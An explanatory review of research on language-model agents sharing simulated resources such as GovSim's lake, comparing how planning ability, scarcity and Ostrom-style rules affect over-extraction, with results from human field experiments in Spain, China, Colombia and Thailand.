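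Models with better scores kept the resource longer. Scores for choosing a harvest accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Scores for calculating the limit accounted for 82% without the statement about equal harvests and 76% with it, and scores for predicting the stock accounted for 69%.

The 92% is less informative than it looks. The test for choosing a harvest uses almost the same prompt as the simulation, so a model that takes too much in the test will probably take too much in the simulation, whatever its reason. The other scores measure reasoning more directly, but more capable models tend to be better at many things, and any of those abilities could have helped them in the simulation.

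Individual models' results on the lake give more detail about where the reasoning broke down. The table includes their scores for calculating the limit when the question stated that everyone catches the same amount. The last column gives the results after the researchers put the limit into each agent's memory.

| Model | Predicts next month's stock | Calculates the limit | Chooses a safe catch | Lake lasts | Lake lasts with limit stated |
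|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 43% | 1% | 1% | 1 month | 1 month |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 0% | 1 month | 12 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 1.4 months | 8 months |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 4% | 1 month | 12 months |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 94% | 45% | 6.6 months | 12 months |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 53% | 12 months | 12 months |

Claude-3 Haiku is the clearest case of a model that overfished because it struggled with the arithmetic. It could rarely calculate the limit, and its groups stopped emptying the lake once they had the figure. Llama-3-70B calculated the limit correctly every time the researchers asked for it, but chose a safe catch in only 4% of its tests. Either it didn't make the calculation when deciding how much to fish, or it did and took more anyway.

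The agent may also have distrusted the others, since it could not reach an agreement with them before the first harvest. The test questions do not rule this out, because their prompt still describes a lake with five fishers.

### One added sentence

The sentence that the researchers added to each agent's memory draws on universalization, the practice in moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In the lake scenario, agents read that the fish population would shrink next month "if everyone fishes more than F tons", where F is one agent's share of the sustainability threshold, or 10 tons when the lake is full.

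In the models and settings where survival could still improve, the sentence added an average of four months to survival time and 29 units to each agent's gain. Survival time rose by an average of about six months on the lake, four on the pasture and three on the river. The sentence also corrected excessive caution in GPT-4o's fishers, who each caught 117 tons over the year instead of 71.

The sentence does not change the payoffs, and it contains no threat of a penalty or request to hold back. Its strong effect suggests that many agents had overfished because they did not see the consequences, which strongly supports the planning view.

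*Theory of Scene* leaves the universalization sentence out of its version of GovSim because it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that the benefit came mainly from the number in the sentence and much less from the principle of universalization. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

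For a model such as Claude-3 Haiku, the number gives the model a result it could not calculate itself. Llama-3-70B could already calculate it, so the sentence must have helped in some other way. It may have drawn the model's attention to the limit when it chose, or given each agent a figure it could expect the others to adopt. Even with the sentence, Llama-3-70B's shepherds lost the pasture in the first month of every run, although the model had calculated the limit for the pasture correctly 97% of the time.

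The sentence also falls short of a full plan. If the lake is down to 60 tons, F is 6, and five agents that each catch 6 tons a month will keep the lake at 60 indefinitely. Catching only 2 tons each for one month would refill it.

### What talking changes

Piatti and colleagues also removed the discussions for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of their runs. Over-usage rose by 22 percentage points, which is too large to be chance. Survival time fell by only about a month and gain fell slightly, and both drops could well be chance.

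The effect of removing discussion varied greatly between settings. GPT-4o's over-usage on the lake rose from 0.4% to 32%, but the lake still lasted twelve months in every run. On the river, GPT-4o's average survival time fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. Qwen-110B's lake lasted longer without discussion, for 10.2 months instead of 6.6. These figures support the claim that communication reduces individual overuse, but not Piatti and colleagues' stronger claim that it is critical for cooperation. Over-usage can rise while the lake stays full, for example if one agent takes 12 tons and another takes 8.

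Discussion can help with planning when agents that have worked out a limit tell it to agents that have not. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* by having two models share one lake. Groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, while groups of only DeepSeek-V3 agents preserved it for the full year.

When four DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first. In one conversation, after it had caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that the lake could not recover if everyone did the same, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. The lake lasted the full year in every run with this mix. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, it lasted the year in only one run out of three. With three or four, it collapsed almost at once,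 because the agents did too much damage before they could talk.

A good planner's influence has limits, though. Four GPT-4-turbo agents could not keep one GPT-4o-mini agent from depleting the lake, and groups with this mix lasted 3.7 months on average.

Piatti and colleagues tried a harder case, in which the overfishing was deliberate rather than a mistake. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on how to share the resource before a fifth joined them. The newcomer's prompt described someone who wanted to make money and did not care whether any fish remained. Across the three settings, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, the average gain from 66 units to 35 and equality from 94% to 72%.

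The lake still lasted the full year in all five runs, and in one example the newcomer took a large first catch and then cut back after talking to the others. The pasture and the river collapsed in every run, at 4.4 and 3.4 months on average, which was soon after the newcomer arrived. The original four also had an instruction to care about their village that the ordinary groups lacked, so the comparison may understate the damage. Better foresight would not have restrained this newcomer, because its instructions gave it no reason to value future catches.

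### Newer models on the same lake

Later experiments confirmed the original results but showed that they did not hold for newer models. Curvo and colleagues ran only the lake scenario, three times per model, and every model that had also been in the original study passed or failed as before. DeepSeek-V3, which was new to the test, caught 119 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini caught all 120, but only when its prompt included the universalization sentence.

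Curvo and colleagues' most puzzling result comes from a setting in which five agents share a house where rubbish builds up. Removing it takes an agent time and effort, and the house becomes unliveable if they remove too little. The arithmetic was designed to match the lake's. Eight of eleven models kept the house liveable for twelve months in every run, whereas only three of them had preserved the lake. The successful eight included Llama-2-13B, which could rarely calculate a safe catch of fish.

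Curvo and colleagues see a parallel with loss aversion, people's tendency to go further to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Another possible explanation is that the agents fail to plan. An agent without foresight would fail on the lake, where the obvious action, catching a lot of fish, destroys the resource, and succeed in the house, where the obvious action, clearing away a lot of rubbish, protects it. The agents in the house also sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but the fishers did not.

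Training in reasoning seems to help too. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, did better than general-purpose models of similar size, though they used more computing power. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit in the prompt, while newer ones handled implicit limits better. Silverio et al. found that even a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, could sustain the resource, whereas Piatti and colleagues had seen success only among the largest models.

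Results from 2026 are even better, though they come from games with different rules. Borah gave four equal agents a pool that doubles each round, with no discussion. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and even GPT-4o-mini preserved the pool for twelve rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. This game is easier than GovSim because each agent also earns money from what remains in the pool. A dollar taken from the pool is worth 33 cents to the agent that takes it, and a dollar left in it is worth 25 cents to every agent, so an agent gains little immediately by taking more.

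Rehm's experiment with an ample lake is closer to the original 2024 experiment, but it uses eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. These models failed less often. Among groups that could talk but not make laws, 29 of 40 runs lasted all twelve rounds, compared with 16 of 80 lake runs in the 2024 experiment. But in 19 of the 40, at least one agent starved or the lake collapsed early, although the lake could supply more than the agents needed.

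### Does better planning cure over-extraction?

Supply matters a great deal even for these newer models, which did far worse when Rehm reduced it. On the middle lake, where all five agents can survive only by saving early and wasting nothing, 8 of 40 runs lasted twelve rounds, and only 2 of those did so without an agent starving.

Either view could explain this drop. The agents may have reacted to the shortage by taking more, or they may have kept taking what they needed, which does no harm on the ample lake, and failed to save while they could.

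If poor planning is the cause, models that reason more should over-extract less when supply is scarce. The evidence for this is mixed. In the energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, higher reasoning effort helped Gemini greatly but not GPT or Grok. Rehm found that extended reasoning raised the share of fatal-lake runs that ended without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but these groups could make laws, and the successful ones had voted members out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a related game in which agents decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Reasoning models tended to free-ride, benefiting from the fund without contributing their share.

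Borah's experiment shows that models can correctly answer direct questions about managing a resource and still destroy it in a game, as Llama-3-70B did in GovSim. In one version, one of the four agents is a "king" that sees what the others have taken and may then take everything left. GPT-4o-mini's groups lost the pool in the first round of every run, and GPT-5's lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Yet in separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest every time, and all six models recognised in at least 92% of cases that restraint would earn more over several rounds than taking the maximum at once.

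So "failure to plan" covers two weaknesses that need different remedies. An agent may be unable to calculate a safe harvest, or it may know the safe harvest and still take more. More capable models are better at the calculation, and stating a limit helps models that cannot do it, but neither guarantees that an agent will stay within the limit.

Even an agent that planned perfectly would sometimes overfish. If the simulation has a one in ten chance of ending each month, a selfish agent that trusts the others should preserve the lake where the remaining fish double but empty one where they increase by only a quarter. Better planning would therefore stop such an agent from overfishing where fish regrow quickly, but lead it to overfish where they regrow slowly.

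## The view that scarcity can teach restraint

Slow regrowth gives users less reason to leave anything behind, but a visible shortage can also be a warning. In some places villagers have limited their use of a local forest only after noticing it was shrinking. If people generally react this way, scarcity partly corrects itself, and models trained on human writing might have learned the same reaction. Economists have tested whether scarcity leads students, farmers and fishers to show restraint, with mixed results.

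### Caution from a poor start

Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2007), in *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, studied 96 students at a Spanish university. Groups of four shared a pool of points for up to 20 rounds and could not talk. In each round, every student divided 20 points between two projects. Each point in project A earned the student 2 points but removed 3 from the pool, while each point in project B earned 1 point and added 0.75 to the pool. The game ended if the pool ran out; otherwise, the four students split what remained at the end.

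Eight groups started with 2,400 points in the pool, eight with 1,200 and eight with 600. The rules were otherwise identical, and in all three versions the pool held steady if each student put 4 points a round into project A.

Students had little incentive to take more. Moving a point from B to A gained a student 1 point immediately but reduced the pool by 3.75, of which the student would have received 0.94 at the end. Even with the smallest pool, four students who never used project A would have finished with 850 points each, whereas four who put everything into it would have emptied the pool in the third round and finished with 120 each.

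| Starting pool | Highest average take the pool could survive for 20 rounds | Average take when the pool held 30 to 40 points per remaining round | Groups that emptied the pool early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 12 | 13.8 | 4 of 8 |
| 1,200 | 8 | 8.3 | 4 of 8 |
| 600 | 6 | 6.2 | 4 of 8 |

The average take over the whole game stayed close to the figures in the second column, so students with the poorest start took about half as much as those with the richest. This is the best experimental evidence that scarcity induces caution. But the students still took more than the 4 points that would have kept the pool steady. On average they budgeted to use up whatever they had in the time available, and half the groups in each version misjudged this or failed to coordinate.

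The caution also lasted. Among students who faced the same current scarcity (third column), those who had begun with plenty took more than twice as much as those who had begun with little. Part of this gap comes from selection, because a group that started with 2,400 points could reach that scarcity only by taking a lot.

Scarcity restrained students much less when their own group had caused it. Osés-Eraso and colleagues separated the effect of the pool's size from that of its latest change. In groups that started with 600 points, students each took 0.6 to 1 point less when the pool was 100 points smaller, depending on the statistical method. They each took 1.6 to 3.7 points more when the pool had just fallen by 100 points. The researchers' explanation is that heavy users found it hard to change their behaviour, so they kept taking the large amounts that had depleted the pool.

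Other players show the same inertia. *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (2020) compared players from two nations and found three types of behaviour that explained why groups overused a shared resource. In two of the three, players had so much inertia that they almost ignored the state of the resource.

### Villages with decades of scarce water

Communities can live with a shortage for generations, much longer than the hour a classroom game lasts. Nie and Yang (2018), in *Resource Scarcity and Cooperation*, studied 312 men from 26 villages in a dry irrigation district in western China. In 1966, when the authorities planned a new reservoir and canals, each village reported how much irrigated land it had. That figure determined both its water quota and how much construction work it owed. Some villages reported far less land than they farmed, and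 have had less water for each unit of farmland ever since. The ratio of farmland to quota ranges from 1 in the best-supplied villages to 2 in the worst-supplied.

The men played a game in anonymous groups of three. Each received 10 yuan a round and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which paid every member half a yuan for each yuan contributed. Each yuan contributed therefore cost the contributor half a yuan but left the group as a whole half a yuan better off. Men from villages with scarcer water contributed more. An increase of one standard deviation in scarcity was associated with contributing about 0.42 yuan more per round, or 7% of the average contribution. The estimated difference between the best- and worst-supplied villages is about 1.6 yuan out of 10.

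Nie and Yang trace this to canal work. Where water is scarce, a clean, well-kept canal matters more, so villagers have more reason to maintain it together, and over time they come to expect cooperation in other matters too. The survey answers fit this account, as men in the drier villages reported less rubbish in the canals and better upkeep of the small canals that farmers maintain themselves.

The villages could have differed from the start, but the most obvious difference would have produced the opposite result. If the most public-spirited villages had volunteered for more construction in 1966, they would have ended up with more water, and the well-supplied villages would now be the more cooperative.

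The study is weaker evidence about extraction, because no village could respond to scarcity by draining the common supply. The quotas capped what each village could use, and sluices on the main canal made it hard to steal water from the others. Long exposure to scarcity also does not always encourage cooperation. Nie and Yang cite a study of Namibian herders that linked such exposure to antisocial behaviour.

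### Fishers who took more than paid

Maldonado and Moreno-Sánchez (2009) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Scarcity Exacerbate the Tragedy of the Commons?*, based on a game played by 230 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast. The fishers played in groups of five. In each of ten rounds without rules or discussion, each fisher privately chose a catch of 1 to 8 units. If the group took more than 20 units in total, fish were scarce in the next round, and each unit took more effort to catch and earned less. If the group took 20 or fewer, fish were plentiful in the next round.

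The researchers compared the catches with the game's Nash equilibrium. For players who ignore later rounds, the equilibrium catch is 8 units each when fish are plentiful and 4 when they are scarce. The group would do best if everyone caught 1.

When fish were plentiful, 83% of catches were below the Nash level, but when fish were scarce, 46% were above it. Players who caught more than the Nash level reduced their own earnings as well as those of others. By the game's payoff formula, a fisher who caught 8 units in a scarce round earned 160 points less than one who caught 4, yet about one in eight catches in such rounds was the full 8. Maldonado and Moreno-Sánchez conclude that scarcity makes the tragedy of the commons worse.

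Their figures also support a milder reading. The fishers cut their average catch from 5.04 units in plentiful rounds to 4.36 in scarce ones, a fall of only 13%, although the Nash level had halved. In plentiful rounds, nobody could exceed the Nash level because it was also the largest catch the rules allowed.

The distribution of catches in scarce rounds is close to what random choice would produce. If players picked a number from 1 to 8 at random, their catches would average 4.5 and half would be above 4. Individual players were not simply guessing, since some kept their catches low throughout and others kept them high, but the group's pattern looks more like a weak response to new payoffs than a rush to take the remaining fish.

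Heavy fishing caused the scarcity, so scarce rounds also contained more heavy fishers. Catches, measured relative to the Nash level, were 46 percentage points higher in scarce rounds. Once the researchers accounted for each player's previous catch, type of group and background, the difference shrank to about 6 points and was only weakly significant. This adjustment may overcorrect, because the researchers had classified groups by how often they exceeded the Nash level.

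A sudden loss of stock may be more dangerous than a gradual one. In *Exogenous degradation in the commons*, Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2015) had people in rural Colombia play ten rounds with a constant resource, then cut it moderately or severely and later restored it. People were slow to reduce their take after a moderate cut, and they immediately took more when the cut left the resource close to full depletion. In *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015) found that people in Ethiopia who faced a scarce forest cooperated less.

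### Farmers who met scarcity first

People may also apply a lesson from a period of scarcity when resources become more plentiful. Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction* with 320 Colombian farmers who had experienced water shortages in their own irrigation. The farmers were placed in groups of five along an imaginary canal. The first farmer took as much water as they liked, and each farmer after that chose from what was left. Half of the groups played four rounds with 20 units of water, then four with 60 and four with 100. The other half had the same amounts in reverse order.

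The table shows, in percentage points, the share of the arriving water that farmers took minus the share that farmers in the same position who began with 100 units took in those first rounds.

| Position and order | 20 units | 60 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the canal, plenty first | +13 | +4 | 0 |
| First on the canal, scarcity first | +8 | +12 | +14 |
| Middle three, plenty first | +11 | +5 | 0 |
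| Middle three, scarcity first | +17 | +15 | +18 |

Farmers who began with plenty took a larger share as the water ran short. Those who began with scarcity also took a large share, but they did not become more generous when the supply grew fivefold. With 100 units in the canal, the middle farmers took a share 18 percentage points larger if they had started with scarcity. The first farmer's share was 14 points larger, but that difference is less certain.

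The middle farmers also took more in the 60-unit rounds if scarcity had come first. Those rounds came midway through for everyone, so growing more selfish with practice would not explain the difference. It might explain the difference in the 100-unit rounds, which came at the end for one half and at the start for the other. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that people who have left little for others may justify it by deciding that the others matter less, although the experiment cannot confirm this motive.

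This seems to contradict the Spanish experiment, where a poor start led to lasting caution, but the two games reward restraint differently. A student who took less from the pool helped keep the game going and would share in whatever remained. A farmer at the top of the canal gained nothing by leaving water, because it went to those below and none of it carried over to the next round. Scarcity may therefore have made the students more prudent and the farmers less generous.

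### Fishers with no other work

Need could make people either less or more restrained. People who live entirely from fishing cannot easily stop for a month when catches are poor, but they also lose most if the fish disappear. Lindahl, Schill and Jarungrattanapong (2021), in *The role of resource dependency for sharing increasingly scarce resources*, expected the first effect to be stronger. They recruited 328 fishers from ten communities in southern Thailand. In five communities, most fishers had no other source of income, while in the other five they could also find other work, such as on plantations, on fish farms or in tourism.

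Groups of four shared a stock of up to 50 fish and could talk freely. After up to six ordinary rounds, the experimenters reset the stock to 50. They also told 56 of the 82 groups that the fish would now reproduce more slowly, without saying whether the change was moderate or severe. In communities with other work, the groups told this left about six more fish in the water in the next round than would otherwise be expected. The effect was not reliably different in dependent communities.

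The fishers could then work out how slow regrowth had become. The table shows the average number of fish left after each catch in the second part of the game, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| Communities | Normal regrowth | Moderately slower | Much slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| With other work | 18.0 | 22.2 | 20.1 |
| Dependent on fishing | 23.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |

The dependent fishers were more careful than the other type with normal regrowth, less careful under moderate scarcity, and about equally careful under severe scarcity. A stock that regrows more slowly stays at the same level only if fishers catch less, so the similar numbers in the last column mean that both types had cut their catches. Each figure comes from only 12 to 17 groups, and the clearest result is that moderate scarcity affected the two types differently.

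Results like these make it hard to describe a single relationship between scarcity and extraction. Pfaff and colleagues cite Ostrom's proposal that a little scarcity may reduce extraction while severe scarcity increases it. The experiment by Blanco and colleagues roughly fits this, but the dependent Thai fishers did the reverse. One possible reason is that the Thai groups still had a full stock and could discuss how to protect it, whereas the Colombian groups lost most of theirs.

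### Less in total, more in proportion

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure restraint. People in these experiments usually took less when resources were scarcer, but not necessarily a smaller fraction of what was available.

| Experiment | Supply | Amount taken | Relative to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osés-Eraso and colleagues | Starting pool of 600 points instead of 2,400 | About half as much | Pool shrank by about 5% of its starting size per round in both cases |
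| Maldonado and Moreno-Sánchez | Stock of 40 units instead of 80 in the payoff model | 13% less | Group's catch rose from 31% to 54% of the stock |
| Pfaff and colleagues, plenty first | 20 units of water instead of 100 | Less | First farmer's share rose by 13 percentage points |

Whether a resource survives depends on how much is taken compared with how much regrows. A group that cuts its catch by 13% while regrowth falls by half is more cautious than before but depletes the resource faster. Even if scarcity teaches restraint, therefore, the resource may not be more likely to survive.

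The source of the scarcity also matters. Osés-Eraso and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Rutte, Wilke and Messick in which people adjusted their harvests more when nature had caused a shortage or surplus than when other people had. When a resource starts out scarce, everyone has a reason to be careful and no reason to blame the others. A shortage that the group has caused is also evidence that others are taking too much, which gives each user a reason to stop holding back.

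Villagers who have lived with scarce water for fifty years have also had time to develop shared expectations and ways of working together, unlike people facing a sudden cut in a game. But the Namibian case suggests that time alone is probably not enough. In the Chinese villages, people could get water only by working on the canals together, so scarcity made them more useful to one another, whereas each additional fisher on a lake is mainly a rival.

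### What could carry over to language models

Some of these effects depend on people's lives outside the game. The Thai fishers' behaviour depended on whether they had other work, and the Chinese farmers' behaviour was shaped by decades of working together on canals. A model told that it is a poor fisher with a family to feed may write and act accordingly, because its training data includes a great deal of text about poor fishers. Its behaviour would then show what the model associates with poverty, which may differ from what poor fishers do.

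The Spanish students' budgeting should transfer more easily to language models. Anyone who knows the size of the pool and the number of rounds can work out that the average take must be lower when the pool starts small, even without a livelihood at stake or a memory of hard times. A capable model could do the same calculation, but most simulations of shared resources hide the number of rounds.

The model experiments on the lake and the energy reserve show only faint signs of caution under scarcity. GPT and Gemini held back somewhat when energy was scarce, but they may have been just as careful when it was plentiful, when restraint made no difference to the reserve. GPT-4o's overcautious fishers in GovSim faced no shortage.

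The agents in the energy experiment also had little chance to learn from scarcity because they had no record of past rounds. The Spanish students, by contrast, found out after every round how much the pool had risen or fallen and how much the group had taken on average.

Researchers could run the human experiments on models with few changes. Testing models with three starting pool sizes under the same rules would show whether they take less when the pool is smaller, and whether they cut back enough. The canal experiment would be even more informative, because an agent's past is text that researchers can edit. They could give one agent memories of lean rounds in which it took most of the water, and give another agent memories of the same rounds in which someone else did. Both agents would then face a full canal. If only the first took too much, that would support the idea that past selfishness,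 rather than scarcity itself, makes later selfishness more likely.

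## The view that rules matter more than supply

In the Chinese villages that Nie and Yang studied, quotas capped each village's water use and sluices made theft difficult, so the villages could not drain their common supply however scarce water became. Researchers in the tradition of Ostrom see this as typical. They think that whether a shared resource lasts depends mainly on the institutions that govern it, rather than on how plentiful it is.

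The cod off Newfoundland were once among the most abundant fish in the world, but fleets had nearly wiped them out by the early 1990s. By contrast, farmers around Valencia, in a dry part of Spain, have shared the water of an unreliable river for more than five hundred years. The GovSim groups that emptied a full lake in a month also fit this view.

Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of rules, because Newfoundland and Valencia differ in much more than their rules. A better test changes the rules while keeping the supply fixed. To show that rules matter more than supply, or that rules still work when supply is short, researchers must also vary the supply, and few have done so.

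Rules can help by providing information, such as how much is safe to take or how much others have taken. They can also change incentives, usually by penalising overuse, or create commitment, so that users can rely on one another's promises.

### What a penalty does to the incentive

The earlier formula for the lake shows how a penalty can offset slow regrowth. Suppose five agents share a lake of 100 tons, the remaining fish increase by a quarter each month, and the simulation has a one-in-ten chance of ending each month. An agent that always takes its fair share of 4 tons a month can expect 40 tons in total. If it empties the lake instead, it gets 84 tons at once. A fine of more than 44 tons would make restraint the better choice, even though the fish would grow no faster.

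The fine must be larger if some violators escape. If monitors detect only half of them, the fine must exceed 88 tons, which is more than the violator caught. An agent without savings could not pay it.

Much smaller fines can deter small violations. An agent that takes one ton too many from the full lake gains a ton now and loses only a quarter of a ton next month, when the group cuts its catch to let the lake refill. A fine of about 0.8 tons would cancel the profit, or about 1.6 tons if monitors catch half of such violations. An agent could pay either fine out of an ordinary month's catch. Close monitoring with small, early penalties can therefore deter overfishing even when a single huge fine would not.

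However, penalties do not increase the supply of fish. If each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive and its fair share is 4, an agent without savings has little reason to keep to its share, whatever the fine.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource for generations with others that had failed to do so. She found that the successful communities' rules differed greatly in detail but shared eight features.

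| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource | From 1483, the Swiss village of Törbel barred outsiders who bought land there from using its common pastures |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Villagers in Törbel could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter |
| Users take part in making the rules | Farmers in Philippine irrigation associations called *zanjeras* set their own rules and elect their own leaders |
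| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Farmers near Valencia take water in turn, so the next in line watches for anyone who takes too long |
| Graduated sanctions: small penalties at first, larger ones for serious or repeated violations | Guards in some Japanese villages demanded cash or sake for minor offences, while the village could banish the worst offenders |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets every week outside the cathedral |
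| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, deposited their agreed list of fishing spots with the mayor and the local police |
| For large resources, several layers of organisation | Nine *zanjeras* formed a federation to maintain a dam they all depended on |

The Alanya fishers show how the principles can reinforce one another. Each September they drew lots for the spots on their list, and then each boat moved one spot along the coast every day. This gave everyone a turn at the best spots. A fisher whose turn it was at one of these had a strong reason to go there and chase off anyone else, so the fishers enforced the rule without paying a guard.

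*Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) stresses that the successful communities Ostrom studied relied on neither state ownership nor privatisation. Successful irrigation systems in many parts of the world follow her principles, and researchers have also applied them to forests, fisheries and rangelands.

Case studies like these cannot easily separate the effect of rules from the effect of supply. Ostrom also described fishers at Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, who had no such system and overfished. But Bodrum had more boats, and their owners had more varied interests, which made agreement harder. Scarcity can also lead a community to make rules. The Valencian farmers had different procedures for normal seasons, low water and severe drought, which they would have had little need for if water had always been plentiful.

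### Covenants and swords

In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", meaning that people keep promises only if someone can force them to. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this idea in the laboratory. Their *Covenants With and Without a Sword* first notes that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke agreements.

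In the experiments, published in 1992, eight people each received tokens in every round and divided them between a private investment and a common pool. The private investment paid 5 cents per token. Each token in the pool paid 23 − 0.25X cents, where X was the total number of tokens the group put in, so the return per token fell as the group invested more.

Compared with the private investment, the pool therefore gave the group an extra

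18X − 0.25X² cents.

The extra return peaks at 324 cents when the players invest a total of X = 36 tokens, or 4.5 each. But a selfish player ignores the losses that an extra token causes the other seven. If all eight players do this, they invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and the extra return falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. At 72 tokens, it is zero.

The researchers then let some groups talk, either once or before every round. They let players in other groups pay a fee to fine another player after seeing what each player had done. The table shows the results for players with 25 tokens a round, with yields as a percentage of the maximum.

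| Condition | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | Decisions that broke an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| One discussion, then fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% | 1% |
| One discussion, group voted for fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
| One discussion, group voted against fines | 56% | 56% | 42% |

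Talk alone worked far better than Hobbes would have expected. One discussion more than doubled the yield without changing anyone's payoffs. It let the group work out the best total investment and let the players exchange promises. Both probably helped, but knowing the best total would not by itself give a selfish player a reason to invest less, so most players seem to have treated their promises as binding.

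When players could fine one another but not talk, the yield rose from 21% to 37%, but they spent so much on punishment that they ended up with 9%, less than they had without fines. Because they couldn't discuss the rules, they had no agreed standard to enforce, and some of the fines looked like mistakes or revenge.

Groups that talked and chose to have fines did best, and they rarely imposed any. Only a handful of groups made this choice, and they may have done well partly because groups that vote for fines differ from those that don't. But the result is consistent with evidence cited in *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing large populations of AI agents, that people comply more with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside.

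Ruan and Zhang also summarise a 1994 book by the same three researchers, in which yields ranged from 37% without communication to 97–100% with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions. Groups generally did better when players had 10 tokens a round instead of 25. The pool was the same, but players with fewer tokens could do less damage to it.

The experiments are strong evidence that rules matter when supply is fixed, but they provide little evidence about scarcity. The pool offered the same returns in every round regardless of earlier use, so the group could not deplete it and never faced a shortage.

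### The same game with language model agents

In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante rebuilt the 1992 experiment with language model agents and concluded that they reproduce its main results. Ruan and Zhang describe a more mixed outcome, in which Dante's groups of five agents reached 100% efficiency when they could both talk and impose sanctions, but failed when they could only talk.

If Ruan and Zhang are right, the agents respond as people do when talk is combined with sanctions, but differ when they can only talk, which brought human groups at least half of the maximum yield. The agents would then behave more as Hobbes expected people to. This finding should count as tentative until someone repeats it, because Ruan and Zhang's description is hard to reconcile with one of the main results from 1992, that talk succeeded without sanctions.

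If talk alone failed, that would also need explaining, since discussion reduced overuse in GovSim. Talk may help agents mainly by giving them information. A fisher that cannot calculate the safe catch can learn it from another fisher. Players in Ostrom's game already know how the pool pays, so they need talk to make promises that the others will trust. Researchers could test this explanation by giving agents the best total investment in the prompt. If talk still did not reduce overuse, the agents would probably be treating promises as empty.

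The original game has a fixed resource, so a faithful copy of it cannot show whether talk and sanctions also protect a scarce one.

### Norms without visible payoffs

Most simulations tell agents exactly how their actions determine their rewards. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves this information out of the prompt because people who fish or farm rarely have it, and because a model might otherwise repeat a cooperative strategy from its training data.

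Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish are left, and the stock regrows logistically. Every agent eats a fixed amount each round and starves if its savings run out. It can pay to punish another agent, and it sees the recent results of a few randomly chosen agents. The agents also propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them, and the program shows everyone the winning rule in the next round. The design thus adds information (the shared rule and others' results) and an incentive (punishment).

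Gupta and colleagues first tried the design on ten agents that followed fixed formulas. Cooperation collapsed faster after they switched off punishment in round 15. They also varied the size of the penalty and the fish's regeneration rate, running each combination 100 times. Larger penalties generally prolonged survival when the regeneration rate was between 0.25 and 0.75. Even in this simple model, the benefit of a penalty depended on how fast the fish grew back.

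They then tested seven language models on a rich lake (regeneration rate 0.6) and a poor one (0.2). The poor lake could replace only a third as many fish, but each agent ate the same amount in both. The agents began with either altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. Some groups had a mixture of the two. A run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

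On the poor lake, groups of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started with altruistic norms, while groups of smaller models failed early whichever norms they started with. On the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved there because they caught too little. The same norm could therefore protect a poor lake but leave groups hungry on a rich one, which illustrates Ostrom's principle that rules must fit local conditions.

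Gupta and colleagues tested which parts of the design helped by removing the vote, the information about other agents, or both, in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What agents had | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither a voted rule nor others' results | 16.2 rounds |
| Others' results only | 17.6 rounds |
| A voted rule only | 27.1 rounds |
| Both | about 23 rounds |

The last figure follows from the average of 21.0 rounds across all four versions, assuming the researchers ran each version equally often, as their statistical tests imply.

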